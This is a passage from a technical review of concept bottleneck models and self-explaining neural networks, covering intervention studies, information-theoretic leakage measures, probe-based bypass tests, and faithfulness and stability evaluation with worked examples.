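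More flexible designs didn't beat the black box on this list either, and the known gap helped show why. In the CEM, a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy, so the concept vectors contained the missing information. A probe trained on familiar feet got between 30% and 90% on the same robots, which suggests that the label predictor had not learned to use the information in that form. ProbCBM, a variant that represents concepts as probability distributions, failed for a different reason. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned "present" or "absent" vector. For concepts that the encoder could not recognise, those two vectors were nearly identical, so the correction discarded information from the image and added almost none.

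On the concept list written by a language model, replacing the CBM's scores with true values lowered its accuracy. To test whether the new values or the loss of the old scores caused this, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, exactly as much as with the true values. They conclude that the model depended on detail in its scores that any yes-or-no answer removes. Corrections to this CBM also set scores to the 5th or 95th percentile, so unusually extreme scores may account for part of the loss.

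The same control shows that a good curve can hide the loss from replacing the CEM's vectors. On the oracle list, substituting the CEM's own rounded answers lowered its accuracy on the affected robots by 16.4 points, while substituting the true values raised it by 18.0, so the benefit of the true values outweighed that loss.

Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the benchmark simplifies real tasks, but they saw a similar pattern on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on people's per-image labels from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a CBM with automatically scored concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%. These figures come from one training run per model. On images of skin lesions, correcting every concept raised the average accuracy over several runs from 69.0% to 83.8% for the CBM trained on people's labels, and lowered it slightly for the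 CBM with automatically scored concepts.

### What simulated correctors leave out

Most intervention curves are computed as if the corrector knew every true value and never hesitated. Some are also computed as if the corrector knew which predictions were wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which applies CBMs to cancer imaging, replaced only the wrong concept predictions, and the ROC-AUC of the diagnosis rose by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper acknowledges that this requires knowing in advance which predictions are wrong, and a clinician would have to check them all to find out.

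People are also sometimes unsure about the concepts they correct. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected graded concept labels for CUB that let annotators express doubt, and used them to test how models handle uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels may help models handle such corrections better.

Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either one alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two human studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a CBM. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, with a model suggesting moves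 in all but the first. Some participants had a slider for each concept and could watch the model's answer change as they moved it.

The participants' changes often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Participants who used the sliders also did not make significantly better decisions themselves. In the dermatology study, they were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%. The studies were too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants also chose whether to intervene (7 of the 12 in dermatology did, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could), so those who intervened may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

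Furby and colleagues count a change as an error correction if the participant moved a concept's slider only once for that input and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 205 of the 336 changes in the two studies were something else, such as trying out values to see how the model reacted. Most changes made with the accurate blackjack model were of this kind.

People may not notice wrong concepts in the first place. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant changed any concept were about five times as high when the model's concepts were wrong as when they were right. Even so, the fitted odds imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of the trials with wrong concepts, or about 35% after excluding people who never used the intervention feature.

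## Does the final prediction use more than the concepts say?

Suppose four species of bird are equally common and a CBM has a single concept, "black wings". Crows and ravens have black wings, while gulls and robins don't. The encoder gives every gull a score of 0.1, every robin 0.4, every raven 0.6 and every crow 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has its own score, so a label predictor that receives the score can identify every bird's species, whereas one that receives only the true concept value can be right at most half the time.

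With four equally likely species, the label has an entropy of 2 bits. The true concept value narrows four species to two, so it shares 1 bit of information with the label. The score narrows them to one, so it shares 2 bits. The excess, as a fraction of the entropy, is

$$\frac{2 - 1}{2} = 0.5$$

This is the concepts-task leakage of the wing score. If the model rounded the score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, the score would carry only 1 bit and the leakage would be 0.

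Leakage can cause a model to predict the wrong label after a user confirms a correct concept prediction. For example, a user who looks at a robin and confirms that its wings are not black replaces the model's score of 0.4 with 0. The label predictor has learned to associate the lowest scores with gulls, so its answer changes from robin to gull. Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this kind of loss of accuracy by replacing a model's scores with its own rounded answers.

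### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept $i$, and of a whole model with $k$ concepts, as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right), \qquad \text{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{CTL}_i$$

Dividing by $H(y)$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true concept does, the difference is attributed to poor concept learning and the leakage is set to 0.

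A concept's score can also carry information about other concepts. For this they define the interconcept leakage (ICL) of each pair, which they then average over all pairs. It compares the mutual information of the two predicted concepts with that of the two true ones, after scaling each by the concepts' entropies:

$$\rho(u, v) = \frac{I(u; v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \rho(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - \rho(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

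If a second concept is true of robins and crows, knowing whether a bird has black wings gives no information about it, so the true concepts share 0 bits. The ICL is 1 if the second score also takes a different value for each species, because either score then determines the other. This duplication can help a model, because the other scores still hold the information when one concept prediction is wrong.

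Researchers had identified leakage before these formulas existed. Espinosa Zarlenga credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that soft concept values let a label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label itself. Parisini and colleagues cite the same work as showing that sequentially trained CBMs leak much as jointly trained ones do. Leakage can occur in sequential training even though the label loss never changes the encoder. For example, an encoder trained only on concepts may be less certain about the wings of robins than about those of gulls, and the label predictor can use that difference alone to tell the two birds apart.

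Real scores are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The ICL needs particular care because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale and can be negative. The CTL avoids this problem by dividing only by the entropy of the label.

The CTL can also miss leakage because it is a difference between two totals, so leaked information can offset missing concept information. If the wing score separated gulls and ravens from robins and crows, it would carry 1 bit about the species, just as the true concept does. The CTL would then be 0, even though the score contained no information about black wings. The conditional measure $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ would be 1 bit. Concept accuracy would be only 50%, so a researcher who reported it alongside the CTL would notice the problem. The CTL also examines one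 concept at a time, so it misses information about the species that appears only when two scores are combined.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the two scores to compare models that differed in one respect. They counted a model as leakier if one score was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. Leakage rose when they reduced the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss. It was higher for models that pass logits than for those that pass probabilities, except at the lowest weights. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when they used a linear label predictor for a task that is not a linear function of the concepts.

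Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. At higher values of $\lambda$, some models did not learn the task properly, and leakage rose again on 3dshapes.

Saralajew and colleagues observed a similar effect of the label loss on CUB. When they added a label loss to their constrained small-patch model, the share of species that a linear probe could identify from the model's scores rose from 43% to 55%. However, concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, which is below the score for marking every concept absent.

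They also concluded that the size of a concept score can carry information about the species beyond the concepts. In a standard CBM, a concept's score is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths, so that only the angle mattered, concept accuracy barely changed (from 82.8% to 81.6%) but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Fixing the lengths also limits every score to between −1 and 1, which may make the label predictor harder to train, so leakage may not explain all of the fall.

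### Impurity scores, purity and shuffled concepts

Two older measures come from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures how well each learned concept predicts the others. For every pair of concepts, the researcher trains a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned representation of concept $i$, and records its AUC in a matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. The matrix $\pi(c, c)$ holds the same results for the true concepts. The score measures how far apart the two matrices are:

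$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Parisini and colleagues object that hard CBMs have an OIS well above zero, about as high as that of soft models with substantial leakage. This is partly because the formula squares differences, so a loss of information counts as much as a gain. Suppose two true concepts predict each other with an AUC of 0.80, and an error-prone hard encoder lowers both values to 0.75. Each concept's predictions carry less information about the other concept than its true values do, but the OIS is still $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05^2}$, or about 0.07.

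They also object that the OIS changes each time it is computed, even for the same trained model, because each computation trains new networks. The resulting uncertainty was usually too large for the OIS to distinguish a leaky model from a cleaner one.

The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several concepts. It measures how well a group of learned concepts can jointly predict a concept $j$ outside the group. Parisini and colleagues found that NIS was high for hard CBMs on every dataset and tended to be lower for the leakier model in a pair.

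To compare the measures, they trained CBMs with different values of $\lambda$ on eight datasets and correlated each measure with the intervention score $S_{\text{int}}$. The CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight (0.72 against 0.44 on CUB, and 0.49 against −0.06 on skin lesions). The ICL, which is closer in purpose to the OIS, outperformed it on only five. The comparison is also limited because $S_{\text{int}}$ can be poor for reasons other than leakage.

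Alshami and colleagues propose a measure called purity, which tests whether each true concept corresponds to one predicted concept and no other. They compare concepts using the variation of information, which is 0 when each value determines the other:

$$\text{VI}(c_i, \hat{c}_j) = H(c_i \mid \hat{c}_j) + H(\hat{c}_j \mid c_i)$$

For the wing score with four values, this is $0 + 1 = 1$ bit. For the rounded score it is 0. They convert the distance into an agreement score and subtract the second-best match $A_i^{(2)}$ from the best match $A_i^{(1)}$:

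$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(A_i^{(1)} - A_i^{(2)}\Big)$$

If the bone-spur predictor has an agreement of 0.9 with true bone spurs, and the joint-space-narrowing predictor has an agreement of 0.3 with them, bone spurs contribute the difference, 0.6. Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets tested. Purity also falls when the true concepts are correlated, which is a property of the data rather than the model. The formula itself doesn't require the best match to be the predictor with the right name, so a model whose "bone spur" and "narrowing" outputs were swapped could still score well.

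A shuffled-concept control tests for leakage by removing the information that concept labels give about the class. The researcher gives each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, retrains the model with the same settings and measures task accuracy. A model that uses only the concept values should then do no better than guessing. Tapli and colleagues ran a similar test using random strings as "concepts", and their CBMs failed it.

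This control shows whether a model can pass class information through its concept scores, but not how much it does so when the concept labels are meaningful. A jointly trained hard CBM can also fail the test, even though it rounds its concept scores. If a concept is present in half the images, the encoder minimizes its concept loss on shuffled labels by predicting about 0.5. The label loss can then push the prediction to either side of the cut-off while barely increasing the concept loss, so the rounded values can still encode the class.

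### Can a probe reproduce the model's answers?

Saralajew and colleagues used a more direct test. They trained CBMs and CEMs on CUB, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores that a user would see. If the model is more accurate than the probe, its answers may rest on something other than those scores. They call the difference in accuracy the bypass gap. They also fitted probes to the CEM's concept vectors and to scores rounded to 0 or 1.

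| Labels and model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| Class-level, CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 points |
| Per-image, CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 points |
| Per-image, CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 points |

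The CEM's vectors contain most or all of the information that its scores lack. With per-image labels, a linear probe on the vectors was about as accurate as the model itself, which also suggests that a linear probe is not too weak to detect this information.

The CBM's gaps are more likely to come from the probe than from information outside the concepts, because a plain CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that the CBM still depends partly on other information. They caution, however, that its label predictor was trained together with the encoder while the probe was fitted afterwards, and that they had no vector probe to separate the two effects. With per-image labels, the gap is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

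In the same audit, rounding the scores of the small-patch model trained on class-level labels raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so the probe must have failed to use some of what the original scores contained. A gap of three or four points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The CEM's 7.2-point gap is stronger evidence, and its 15.3-point gap is much too large to explain this way.

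A small bypass gap does not mean a model is free of leakage. The CBM trained on per-image labels has a gap of only 1 point, but its scores support 57% accuracy, compared with the 37.5% reference for the true concepts. The extra information is in the scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues add that these results come from one dataset with noisy labels, and they caution against treating them as a general estimate of leakage in CBMs.

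### Do hard concepts prevent leakage?

Parisini and colleagues use the term "hard CBM" only for models that are trained independently and pass only 0s and 1s, which they say cannot leak by definition. In their experiments, the CTL and ICL of hard CBMs did not differ significantly from zero. Alshami and colleagues found almost no concepts-task leakage in three hard CBM variants, and more in soft ones, particularly on the two datasets with part concepts. Park also reports no leakage in a model that passes binary concepts.

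The CTL makes this result almost inevitable when there are many classes. A yes-or-no value can carry at most 1 bit, and the species label in CUB has an entropy of about 7.6 bits, so no hard concept can have a CTL above 0.13. The limit is usually lower. With class-level labels, a concept that is true of a fifth of the species carries 0.72 bits about the label, so its CTL can be at most $(1 - 0.72)/7.6$, or about 0.04. But even if each value has a small CTL, a model has 112 of them, and eight suitably chosen bits are enough to distinguish 200 species.

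Saralajew and colleagues therefore object that rounding does not remove species information. With class-level labels, an encoder that recognises the species can transmit it perfectly in 0s and 1s. The CTL would then be 0, because the predictions would match the true values exactly. Their results with per-image labels support the objection. The CBM's rounded scores identified 52.1% of species, again well above the 37.5% reference. This CBM used soft scores during training, and noisy annotations may have lowered the reference, but the comparison shows that rounded scores can still carry a lot of information about the species.

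Perfect concept accuracy does not necessarily limit leakage. The wing score, for example, combines perfect concept accuracy with a CTL of 0.5. Parisini and colleagues measured clearly different leakage scores for two 3dshapes models that both had 100% concept accuracy. Alshami and colleagues suggest, however, that near-perfect concept accuracy did limit leakage in their soft models.

### Low leakage scores in models that bypass their concepts

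A leakage score measures leakage only in the values used to compute it. Suppose a model outputs "black wings" as either 0 or 1 but predicts the species directly from the photograph. The CTL of the "black wings" output is 0, even though that output doesn't affect the prediction.

One of the models that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, the energy-based CBM (ECBM) of Xu and colleagues, has such a route. It uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, until someone intervenes, to predict the label. With the concept list written by a language model, ECBM identified 84.5% of the robots before any correction. When a perfect corrector could change at most one concept per robot, accuracy fell to 67.6%. Even a very low CTL for its concept scores would not rule out this dependence on the image encoding.

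CEMs raise a similar problem because they report probabilities but predict from vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in a CEM's probabilities while its vectors came to hold more information about other concepts. A researcher who scored only the probabilities would conclude that the model leaked less. Applying the CTL to the vectors does not solve the problem, because estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. A value for a 16-dimensional vector can't be compared fairly with one for a yes-or-no label, so Parisini and colleagues compared vectors only with vectors from other CEMs.

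Parisini and colleagues also describe alignment leakage, which can make corrections look more useful than they are. A correction selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the concept's true value. Because CEMs receive corrections during training, they can learn to put more information about the class into that vector. Correcting "black wings" then helps partly because the selected vector contains extra information about the species. They found alignment leakage on TabularToy and CUB, but not on their other three datasets.

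### Is some leakage necessary?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage undermines interpretability because a user can no longer trace the answer to the concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts records. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A clinician can't detect this by reading the score, and correcting the score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

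They advise testing the concept set first. If no label predictor can do the task well from the true concepts, and nobody can supply the missing concepts, they consider the task unsuited to a concept-based model. They accept that some leakage may be tolerable in some uses, particularly in soft CBMs trained with a high $\lambda$.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this would rule out most real tasks, because real concept sets are rarely complete, and that the aim should be to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part $U_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$, with $R$ standing for all the remainders together:

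$$\text{sufficiency:} \quad I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

$$\text{localisation:} \quad I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i}) \approx I(y; U_i \mid R_i, \hat{c}_{-i})$$

The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. Sufficiency requires the remainder to contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation requires the part that a correction changes to contribute to the label exactly what the concept itself contributes.

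In the example with four species, suppose the label predictor receives "black wings" as 0 or 1, along with a separate unit that is 0 for gulls and ravens and 1 for robins and crows. Together, the two values identify every species, so sufficiency holds. The unit alone can't separate a gull from a raven, so "black wings" still contributes its full bit and localisation holds too. If the encoder misses a raven's black wings, a user can correct that value, and the answer changes from gull to raven. But if the unit identified the species by itself, "black wings" would add no information, localisation would fail, and correcting the value might not change the label predictor's answer.

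The original wing score contains the same information as the first of these models, but in a single number. Correcting that number overwrites all of the information, including the detail that separates robins from gulls. How a model stores the extra information therefore matters as much as the amount.

Even benign leakage doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to corrections, because the label predictor may ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages it to use them by adding the task loss with every concept set to its true value:

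$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c));\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after all the corrections. Minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency if localisation already holds. The argument for localisation is a conjecture that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected values is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere. In an experiment that gives the conjecture some support, an ordinary network trained with this loss, but without any concept loss, learned to respond to corrections of 22 chosen units, and those units predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%.

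The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled units to the concept units. The comparison model was an independently trained CBM with almost no leakage. Both had linear label predictors.

| Model | Concept AUC | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM with $L_{\text{int}}$ | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| Independent CBM | 93.9% | 47.6% |

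The hybrid model also had a larger area under its intervention curve. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so the unlabelled units must contain information that the 22 concepts lack.

These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but they don't show that missing concepts cause the whole 26-point difference. On a version of CUB with 22 concepts, Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true concept values, and it got 83.6% of species right, compared with 47.6% for the independent model and 73.3% for the hybrid model. Much of the independent model's shortfall therefore seems to come from errors in predicting the 22 concepts, although the two studies used different label predictors. A better concept encoder might close part of the gap without any leakage.

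Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the largest weights in the two label predictors. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights, about as many as two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds (4.5). Without $L_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was only 2.0. The paper concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent one. But the largest weights don't show how much of the prediction comes from the concepts. If five concepts had weights of 1, 500 other units had weights of 0.05, and every unit was fully active, the concepts would contribute 5 to the species' score and the other units 25.

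$L_{\text{int}}$ also doesn't work equally well in every design. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, it made a joint CBM more accurate than the independent one before correction. But the joint CBM's accuracy fell as concepts were corrected, because each correction overwrote leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may also make corrections much less effective when new data differ from the training data, and considers the learning of accidental correlations a legitimate concern for neural networks in general.

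The remaining disagreement is about how much of a model's reasoning a user can reconstruct. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user can't fully work out a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but argues that the same is true of any model with an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This overlooks how predictable a hard CBM can be even when its concepts are incomplete. If its only concept is "black wings", it might call every black-winged bird a crow. It would misclassify ravens, but a user who knew the rule could predict each answer and see why it was wrong. A leaky model with the same concept would classify the ravens correctly, but the concept wouldn't explain why it chose raven over crow.

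The better choice depends on whether the user mainly needs the answer or the reasons for it. Someone sorting bird photographs may accept the extra accuracy. A clinician who must justify a treatment has more reason to want a model whose displayed concepts fully determine its answer, or at least to know how much of the model's accuracy those concepts account for. Saralajew and colleagues, who agree that some leakage can be benign, recommend reporting the accuracy of a probe on the concept scores alongside the model's accuracy.

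## How are self-explaining neural networks evaluated without concept labels?

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) learns its concepts without labels, so there are no true values for measuring concept accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead evaluate whether people can understand the model's explanations, whether the explanations reflect how the model computes its answer, and whether they stay similar for similar inputs.

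### The model and its loss

A SENN's concept encoder $h$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept values. A second network, $\theta$, turns the same input into $k$ relevances, which are the weights of the concepts. The prediction is the weighted sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

With concept values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and relevances of 2, 1 and −1, the score is $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If there are several classes, each has its own relevances, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The explanation of a prediction is the full list of concept values and relevances.

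In a CBM with a linear label predictor, the weights are the same for every input. In a SENN they vary, which makes the model more flexible but can make its explanations misleading. A relevance of 2 suggests that raising the concept value by 0.1 will raise the score by 0.2, but this holds only if the relevance itself barely changes. The training loss therefore has three terms:

$$L_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_\theta(f) + \xi\, L_h(x, \hat{x})$$

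$L_y$ is the usual label loss. $L_\theta$ penalises relevances that do not behave like the coefficients of a linear model in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$L_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J^h_x(x) \big\rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how fast the score changes with each input value, and the matrix $J^h_x(x)$ measures the same for each concept value. If the relevances were constant, the two terms would be equal. When they vary, the product rule gives the difference:

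$$\nabla_x f = \sum_i \theta_i \nabla_x h_i + \sum_i h_i \nabla_x \theta_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_\theta = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert$$

The penalty is thus the size of the part of the gradient that comes from changing relevances. Take a model with one input and one concept, $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, so that $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the relevance is 3, so a reader would expect raising $x$ by 0.1 to raise the score by 0.3, but the score rises by 0.61. The gradient is 6, so the penalty is $6 - 3 = 3$. However, a concept with a value of 0 adds nothing to the penalty, no matter how fast its relevance changes.

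The loss term $L_h$ pushes the concepts to preserve information about the input. A decoder network reconstructs the input $x$ from the concept values alone, and $L_h$ grows with the difference between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A sparsity penalty encourages the model to describe each input with only a few concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also want concepts that people can understand, but nothing in the loss measures this. Instead, after training, they illustrate each concept with its prototypes, the training examples with the highest values for it.

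When the columns of a data table already have a meaning, self-explaining neural networks use them as the concepts instead of learning concepts, so $h(x) = x$.

### Explicitness and faithfulness

Explicitness is whether an explanation is immediately understandable, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assess it by inspecting examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the prototypes of one concept seemed to show diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the concepts mostly captured colours and patterns such as stripes. When the model mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error. Inspecting a few examples doesn't measure how often the explanations make sense.

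Faithfulness has a numerical test. The researcher removes one concept at a time by setting its relevance to 0, and records how much the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ falls. The score is the correlation between these drops and the relevances:

$$\Delta_i(x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x,\, \theta_i := 0), \qquad \text{faithfulness}(x) = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(\theta_i(x),\, \Delta_i(x)\big)$$

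In the example above, the sigmoid function turns the score of 1.5 into a probability of 0.818. Removing each concept in turn gives the following results.

| Concept | Value | Relevance | Contribution | Score without it | Probability without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.063 |

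The correlation between the relevances (2, 1, −1) and the drops is 0.94, so the relevances look faithful. But if the value of concept 3 were −2, its contribution would be +2, and removing it would cause the largest drop of the three. The correlation would then be −0.94, although the relevances are the same and the model still adds up its concepts exactly as the explanation shows.

In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student reproduction, Hussain et al. point out that a concept's contribution is determined by the product $\theta_i h_i$, not by the relevance $\theta_i$ alone. This matters for the original tests on tabular data because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled many columns to a mean of 0, which makes every below-average value negative.

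Using the products instead would make the test too easy. In a two-class model with a single score, removing a larger contribution always causes a larger drop, so ranking concepts by contribution and by drop would give exactly the same order, even if the concepts were meaningless to people. This kind of faithfulness concerns only the model's last step, from concepts to answer.

### Stability

Stability is measured by how much the relevances can change between an input and its neighbours, relative to the change in the concept values:

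$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2}$$

$B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The ratio is a local version of a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how fast a function can change. Lower ratios are better. If a neighbour has relevances of 1.7, 1.4 and −1 instead of 2, 1 and −1, the relevances differ by $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. If the concept values also differ by 0.1, the ratio is 5. For data with discrete values, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a weaker version that compares only examples in the dataset.

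The score also depends on the scale of the learned concepts, which is arbitrary. Doubling all the concept values and halving all the relevances would reduce the ratio from 5 to 1.25 without changing any predictions. Stability scores are therefore easier to compare when the concepts are fixed input columns than when each model learns its own.

### The original experiments and their reproductions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENNs on MNIST, CIFAR10, several standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labelled with risk scores from a commercial algorithm. On the UCI and COMPAS data they used the input columns as concepts, so those results don't evaluate learned concepts.

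"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" compares the stability of SENN's explanations with that of methods that explain a network after training, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate each input's importance by varying the inputs. In one MNIST example, adding slight noise changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from these methods changed considerably. SENN had much better stability scores across the datasets tested. If anything, the test favoured the other methods, because the search for nearby inputs with the least stable explanations could follow gradients for SENN but was limited to 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the rest. It may therefore have missed the other methods' worst cases.

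Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ made the explanations more stable. On COMPAS, for example, a model trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations for two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. On MNIST, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% at $\lambda = 1$, the highest value tried. On COMPAS and a UCI breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but also reported that the penalty often improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting.

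Hussain and colleagues rebuilt the model from the paper's description because the public code seemed to contain a major bug. The accuracies in their code repository, also called *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, are close to the original ones.

| Dataset | Original SENN | Reproduction | Comparison model in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% (SENN with no stability penalty) |
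| COMPAS | 82.0% | 80.9% | 78.5% (logistic regression) |
| CIFAR10 | 78.6% | not tested | none |

They could not reproduce two other findings. Accuracy fell much more as $\lambda$ rose than the original paper reports, and examples whose explanations made sense were hard to find and not typical. They add that MNIST and COMPAS are too simple to show that SENNs match the best ordinary networks.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) also disputes the claim of competitive accuracy. It found that SENN's design made it much less accurate on the UCI breast cancer data than an ordinary network trained to be easier to explain afterwards.

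Hussain and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the prototypes. Showing the examples with the highest values for a concept is arbitrary, and those with the lowest values could suggest a different meaning. Sparsity also doesn't stop concepts from overlapping, so one concept might mix a digit's thickness with its roundness. The researchers replaced the concept encoder with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution and here encourages the concepts to vary independently. They could then illustrate a concept by changing its value and decoding the result into a series of images. This made the concepts easier to interpret, but two of them still overlapped.

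Another student project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, plotted the concept values of 4,000 MNIST test images and found signs of gaps in a SENN's concept space. When the students added noise to the concept values and decoded them, the images were less recognisable than those from their variational SENN. They argue that both the relevances and the concept encoder should be stable.

### Stable relevances with unstable concepts

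Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed how much the concept values can change while the relevances stay nearly the same. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, then altered images slightly to bring their concept values close to those of a different digit, $x_t$, without changing the predicted label:

$$\min_{x^* \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; \lVert h(x^*) - h(x_t) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, L_y\big(f(x^*), y\big)$$

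Here $\lambda$ weights the label loss, which keeps the prediction correct. In one case, a 9 was altered so that its concept values resembled those of a 2. It still looked like a 9 and the model still classified it as one, but a user reading the concepts would have seen an explanation suited to a 2. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

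The stability measure cannot detect large changes in the concept values, which are half of the explanation, because it divides the change in relevances by the change in concept values. If an alteration changes the relevances by 0.1 and the concept values by 5, the ratio is 0.02, an excellent score.

Zheng and colleagues also tested PrototypeDL, a model whose concepts are distances to learned example images. Its relevances are constant, so its ratio is 0 for every input, the best possible score. They could still alter an image of a 2 so that the closest example image was a 0, without changing the predicted label. They suggest training the concept encoder on such altered images or limiting how fast $h(x)$ can change with $x$. Researchers could measure this rate of change by reporting $\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert / \lVert x - x' \rVert$ alongside the original ratio.

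### Comparing learned concepts with annotated ones

If a dataset has concept labels, a researcher can leave them out of training and use them only to examine what the SENN has learned. Koh and colleagues did this with the knee x-rays. They trained a SENN with ten concepts to predict the grade, replacing its small networks with the type used in their CBMs. They then fitted linear probes to predict the ten annotated signs from the SENN's concept values.

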